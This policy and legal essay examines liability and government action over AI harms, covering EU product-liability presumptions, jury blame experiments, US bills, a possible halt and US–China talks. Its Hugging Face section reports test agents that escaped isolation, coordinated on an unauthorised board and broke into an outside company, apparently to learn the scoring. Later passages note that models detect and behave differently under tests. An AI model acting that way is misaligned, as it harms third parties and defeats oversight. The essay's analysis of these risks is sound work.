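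Both ways require ChatGPT to be a product, but OpenAI says it is a "dynamic online service". OpenAI also argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. To prove causation, the families would still need to show that safer answers would have led this person to act differently, which is at least as uncertain as what the police would have done.

### The presumptions in European law

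The European Union has dealt with some of these difficulties in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but sometimes the court must presume one or more of these:

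| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially because the product is technically complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

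The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They shift much of the burden of uncertainty from the victim to the company, as the Sendai judges did in the Fukushima case when they presumed that the measures the evacuees proposed would have worked.

If a similar shooting happened in France in 2028, after the attacker had long conversations with a chatbot released the year before, the victims' families could ask the court to order the company to hand over the logs and safety tests. If the logs showed a defect, the families would not necessarily have to prove that better answers would have stopped the attacker. The court could presume causation if they persuaded it either that a killing by the user is typical of that defect or that the causal link was likely. The second presumption helps most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, not just find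 it more probable than not.

The user's crime would not reduce the company's liability to the victims, because under the directive a manufacturer stays fully liable when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive would help a claimant much less with the company's failure to call the police. The claimant could try to argue that reporting is part of the product, but it looks more like a decision by the company's staff.

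### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second case, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computers. No outside user was involved. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

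METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

These findings suggest fairly clearly which precautions failed or were missing. The agents should not have been able to reach each other or an outside company, and somebody should have noticed 70,000 messages. The dates suggest that detection was the worst failure, since the victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI has since introduced closer monitoring and moved its most advanced training off the live internet. American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies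 might otherwise avoid making improvements. But a claimant can use one to rebut a company's claim that the precaution was impossible.

OpenAI also had some warning. In February 2026 it had released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk, so it knew months before the test that its models might be dangerous in this way. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. These incidents would have been the most useful warning, but Anthropic disclosed them only on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, so OpenAI could not have learned from them in time unless someone had told it privately.

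This case differs greatly from Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI chose the agents, the task, how many copies to run and the computers they ran on. Preventing the attack did not depend on police responding well, and no stranger freely decided to commit a crime. The simplest but-for question is easy to answer, since the attack would not have happened without the test.

It is fairer to compare the test with the same test under working isolation and with people watching than with no test at all, since companies use such tests to find out what their models can do. This counterfactual is unusually easy to check, because OpenAI could run similar agents many times on a closed copy of the network, with and without each precaution, and count how often they tried to get out and how soon someone noticed. Nobody can rerun the months between June 2025 and February 2026 to see what a call to the RCMP at the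 start would have changed.

OpenAI might say that it could not foresee what the agents would do, but this defence has little force here. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the problem created by such unpredictability a "responsibility gap". As Krook explains it, the makers of a machine that acts unpredictably lack the control that would make them responsible for what it does, and so does everyone else. But a company can generally be liable for negligence if it could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen how the harm would come about. Even without predicting an unauthorised message board, OpenAI could have known that hundreds of agents told to attack computers might attack the wrong ones.

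In September 2026 Altman said that some accidents are unavoidable. This is very likely true of the industry as a whole, because a company that runs enough tests will eventually get one wrong, but it doesn't make any particular accident unavoidable. We can be sure that some people will die on the roads next year and still find afterwards that a sober driver or a working brake would have prevented most of the deaths. A company that expects accidents also has more reason to limit their damage, for example by running 20 agents before it runs 1,200.

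### Whom people blame

British Columbia has asked for a jury, so the outcome may depend partly on how ordinary people think about cause and blame when an AI is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a fictional story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after talking to a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how far it could have foreseen them, and how much it was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

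In the first experiment, with 50 people, Brown only asked the AI to make money quickly, and the AI decided to hack the bank. People rated the AI at 80 as a cause and Brown at 42. The second experiment, with 162 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What happened in the story | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
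| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first of these stories, people thought removing the user would have changed the outcome about as much as removing the AI, but they still rated the user as much more of a cause. So they were not simply applying a but-for test. This result agrees with what Henne and colleagues found about the unoiled machine.

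The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When the AI told a man to hack the bank and he obeyed, people rated him as more of a cause than the AI, at 83 against 57. People had also blamed the human more when he gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as much less free to do so.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to OpenAI, because it added the company that had built the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in tests that its system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Brown only asked for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. The 159 participants rated the developer about as much a cause as Brown in the first version, and about as much a cause as the AI in the second. They judged the developer about equally harshly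 whether it had ignored its tests or never run them. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of Brown, especially when he had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

The last experiment, with 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, even though his own conduct was the same. So a lawyer could influence a jury just by describing an AI system as one machine or as several.

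These are small studies of a single invented crime, and some of the comparisons are between groups recruited for different experiments. The AI in the story also did the hacking itself, whereas a person carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The results still suggest that a jury would see the attacker as the main cause but would not excuse OpenAI just because she acted deliberately. Participants rated a developer that had evidence of danger and went ahead nearly as high as the man who ordered the crime. In a case like Hugging Face, people might put much of the blame on the agents, which cannot pay for the damage, but the experiments suggest that people would also hold the developer responsible.

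## Whether governments could avoid an AI catastrophe

None of the stories in these experiments included a regulator. After a real AI catastrophe, many people would also blame the government, since it could have made rules for the company or stopped it. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so a government can still ask which measures would lower the risk most. That is a different question from which omission would look worst at a later inquiry.

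Suppose, with invented figures, that one rule would cut the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic from 3 per cent to 1, and another would cut the risk of losing control of an advanced system from 20 per cent to 18. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the rules are equally valuable, because each lowers the risk by two percentage points. If the government adopts neither rule and a catastrophe happens, the probability that the missing rule would have prevented it is two-thirds for the epidemic but only a tenth for the loss of control, assuming the rules never cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A court using the 50 per cent test would therefore hold the government liable for the epidemic but not for the loss of control, and a minister who cared only about blame would adopt the first rule and ignore the second. Liability in proportion to the lost chance would remove this reason to favour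 the first rule, because the expected payment for omitting either rule would be the same.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office also published details of a House bill written in response, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would track how far AI systems can do the research that produces their successors.

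In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. That month, more than 20 researchers published a paper with some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, 2026).

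After a catastrophe, such warnings would help establish what officials could have foreseen. A minister who had read them could not claim that nobody had thought of the danger. But a warning can be too weak to require action, as the Tokyo High Court decided in the case of TEPCO's directors. The AI warnings are fairly specific about the danger, which is that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it. They are much less specific about how likely this is to end in catastrophe, or when.

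Experts disagree about when AI will outperform people and how large the risk is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade, and a few think it has already happened. The paper also quotes a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat at all.

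Expert disagreement about when a catastrophe might happen and how large the risk is weakens a warning, because a careful government needs to know both to decide which precautions it must start now and how much they are worth. An official who waits can cite respectable experts who advised waiting. But disagreement is a better excuse for rejecting drastic measures than for rejecting modest ones. If half the experts an official trusts put the risk at 10 per cent and the other half put it at zero, a reasonable estimate is about 5 per cent, which might not justify closing an industry but easily justifies making companies report accidents.

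An official might also suspect that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. That is a fair reason for caution about a chief executive's essay. It is less convincing for the July statement, because its signatories asked for help slowing the work they are paid to do.

### Binding national rules

The US government has the most power over AI, because most of the leading developers are American. So far it has relied mainly on promises. In September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force (for "super intelligence"), has since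 given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had binding powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly concern models on the European market. They give the Commission little control over what an American company does with a model before releasing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal test.

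In September, US senators discussed a draft bill that would have given AI developers a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Like the duty to prevent genocide, this duty would have concerned conduct, but a company could have breached it before any harm occurred. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

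By December, three stronger bills were before Congress, none of which would override stricter state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

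The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), also defines a catastrophe. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A regulator could apply this definition without using the but-for test. The maximum penalty in that version was $1 million per violation per day, according to the office's summary, or $365 million a year for one violation, which the largest developers could afford.

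Passing any of these bills will be difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators. AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, although 64 per cent of Americans in its September poll said AI was developing too fast.

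The SAFE AI Act's timing is another problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. By then, according to the September paper, AI might already be automating months of research.

METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, which is some evidence that inspections would help. But Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently when they do. A dangerous model might therefore pass an inspection.

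Regulators must also be willing to use their powers. Japan's minister could have ordered TEPCO to protect Fukushima Daiichi and never did.

Another House bill, which Rep. Lieu's office calls the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. This is a sensible minimum, but a switch helps only if someone knows in time to use it, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

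Binding rules would probably make accidents like the one at Hugging Face less common. It is much harder to say whether they would prevent people from losing control of a system far more capable than today's, because nobody has been able to test the rules on such a system.

### A halt by one state

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further. It would require companies to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, is also asking for a halt to all frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

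Congress could order American companies to stop developing superintelligence. But regulators would need an enforceable definition of it, and a halt would reduce the risk much less if developers abroad took over the work.

Some opponents of a halt also consider AI dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States had to stay ahead partly because superintelligence is dangerous. With a healthy lead, it could give up some of its advantage at the critical moment to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. He feared that if China built superintelligence first, totalitarian rule might become permanent. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits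 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, a unilateral halt would leave the most dangerous work to developers whom the US government cannot inspect, and Americans would be less able to defend themselves if that work went wrong.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence,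 at least in public, but they warn that it might start if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

Bessent also weakened his own case by saying that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If so, the United States might be able to stop for a year and still be ahead. An opponent could answer that Chinese companies can make good models with fewer or older chips, and can get some American ones. But the US government controls much of the American supply. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. In November it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. If the government refuses to halt because China might catch up, it can hardly justify approving chip sales that would help China do so.

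The claim that a halt "only moves the risk" also assumes more than it seems to. A halt by one country can lower the risk even if the remaining developers are more careless, because they might never reach the dangerous stage. Suppose the United States and China together create a 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. If the United States stops, there is a 60 per cent chance that China reaches the dangerous stage by itself, and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk then falls to 7.2 per cent (0.6 × 0.12). If China were certain to reach that stage, the halt would instead raise the risk to 12 per cent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm of Chinese domination, which opponents of a halt may fear just as much.

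Nobody has good evidence about how likely China would be to continue developing AI if the United States stopped. No major state has stopped, and OpenAI's pauses were far too short to show how rivals respond when a leading developer does. A temporary American halt combined with strict chip controls might well reduce the risk. An indefinite halt seems much less likely to do so unless China also agrees to stop.

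### A verified agreement between the United States and China

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover ways of testing models before release and that each side would have a direct channel for alerting the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

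At Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to set minimum guardrails. The clearest commitment Bessent described afterwards was that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

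This could prevent some disasters. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a poorly isolated test, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent escalation. But none of these commitments limits what companies in either country may build.

A treaty that did so would need verification, because each side would otherwise fear that the other was cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this under a 1987 treaty, when they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and allowed each other's inspectors to check. AI systems are harder to count than missiles because they can be copied in minutes, so inspectors would probably have to count chips and data centres instead. Even that may be difficult. US officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, was smuggling restricted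 chips. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make counting chips useless.

Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if a treaty fails. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing a safety technique requires little trust and no inspectors, but it would help only if researchers found a technique that worked.

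If both sides kept it, a verified agreement would reduce the risk most, because it would limit the two countries most able to build superintelligence. But it also depends most on decisions that neither government has shown much sign of making.

### Whether believing in inevitability makes it so

Some American legislators have assumed that nobody can stop AI development. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped short passages by theme and found that senators often adopted three ideas from industry witnesses: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

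An Nvidia executive told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor in another hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that this belief led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI down, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

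The belief that a halt to AI development would fail could fulfil itself. Congress can pass laws that stop American companies, but if most members vote against a halt because they expect it to fail, it will fail. A senator who thinks a hurricane is inevitable, by contrast, has no effect on the hurricane. The belief could also spread to China, whose leaders have more reason to hurry if they hear that the United States will never slow down.

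But Leach's study shows only that senators expressed the belief, not that it changed what they did. She chose representative quotations and did not compare senators who held the belief with those who did not. Blumenthal's record is evidence against a strong effect. In September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models, so he evidently thought Congress could regulate AI even if it would not pause it. His remark may also have been a political prediction, and no pause followed.

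Congress had several other reasons not to act, including industry lobbying, Republicans' preference for supporting innovation and the need for 60 votes in the Senate. These may have been enough to prevent action on their own, so changing senators' minds about a pause might have made no difference.

The events of 2026 suggest that the belief is not very hard to change. After a summer of accidents, members of both parties introduced bills that would let the government block models, and Sanders proposed banning superintelligence outright. A self-fulfilling belief should be harder to change. The belief probably made delay more comfortable in 2023 and 2024 without causing it. It is still a poor excuse for a legislator, because Congress helps decide whether development will continue.

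### AI compared with earlier failures

Past disasters can help us judge how strong a later case against the US government might be:

| State and danger | Control over the source | Known precaution | How often it had happened before | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: a tsunami at Fukushima | Could give TEPCO orders | Walls and watertight doors | Large tsunamis on the same coast | Very little |
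| Serbia: genocide at Srebrenica | Strong influence over the killers | Pressure on their leaders, with uncertain results | Mass killings earlier in the war | Some |
| Britain: the first wave of COVID-19 | None over the virus, but a lot over people's contacts | Less contact | Many earlier epidemics | Little, once the virus was spreading |
| Switzerland: climate change | About a thousandth of emissions | Lower emissions | A long record of rising temperatures | Almost complete |
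| United States: loss of control over AI | Could give orders to most leading developers | Stopping, but nothing proven short of that | Never on a large scale | Heavy, mainly on China |

The United States has more control over AI than most of these states had over the danger they faced. So many of the leading companies and chip designers are under its laws that it cannot argue, as Switzerland could, that its share of the problem is too small to matter. China's conduct would at most partly excuse a failure to stop AI development, and it would not excuse a failure to require better isolation of dangerous tests, because that isolation would protect Americans whatever China did.

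The government would have a better defence on precautions. Japan knew how to build a seawall, but nobody has yet shown how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Stopping AI development would work, as shutting down Fukushima Daiichi would have, but it is the hardest precaution to argue that anyone was obliged to take.

The lack of precedent also makes it harder to blame the government. TEPCO had the tsunami of 1896 as a precedent, whereas the break-ins of 2026 show only that agents sometimes get out of a test, not how often this might lead to mass deaths. But governments can take too much comfort from a clean record. Rendall and colleagues think that states behave as if deterrence will work forever because there has been no nuclear war so far.

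### A catastrophe that leaves no inquiry

If AI killed everyone, no inquiry or court could decide afterwards what Congress should have done in 2026, and no later government could learn from the mistake. The avoidability test would therefore be useful only before the catastrophe.

Liability would also do much less to deter companies from risking human extinction. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company that cared only about damages would spend money to prevent a billion-dollar break-in, but nothing extra to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to sue. Its managers would die too, but each may think the danger is remote or that a rival will cause the extinction anyway. This is a strong reason to punish companies for creating the risk itself, as British health and safety law does.

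Applying the test before a catastrophe requires specifying the same parts of the claim that an inquiry would need afterwards. A legislator might say that if Congress gives the commerce secretary emergency powers by March 2027, the chance of a particular catastrophe over the next five years will fall from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. The probability of necessity does not apply, because it assumes that the catastrophe has happened. Congress would instead need to judge whether the reduction of one percentage point outweighs the drawbacks of granting the powers. Hindsight bias cannot affect such estimates, because nobody knows the outcome yet, but they also cannot yet be checked against events.

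Inquiries into smaller accidents can supply some of the missing evidence. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of House members, plans to assess the causes of incidents in which AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. Investigators can find out which safeguards failed and how long people took to notice. They may learn less about a future system capable enough to hide what it is doing.

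Most of the AI catastrophes that legislators are preparing for would leave survivors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. After an accident on that scale, a court could still examine what officials had read in 2026 and what they did about it.
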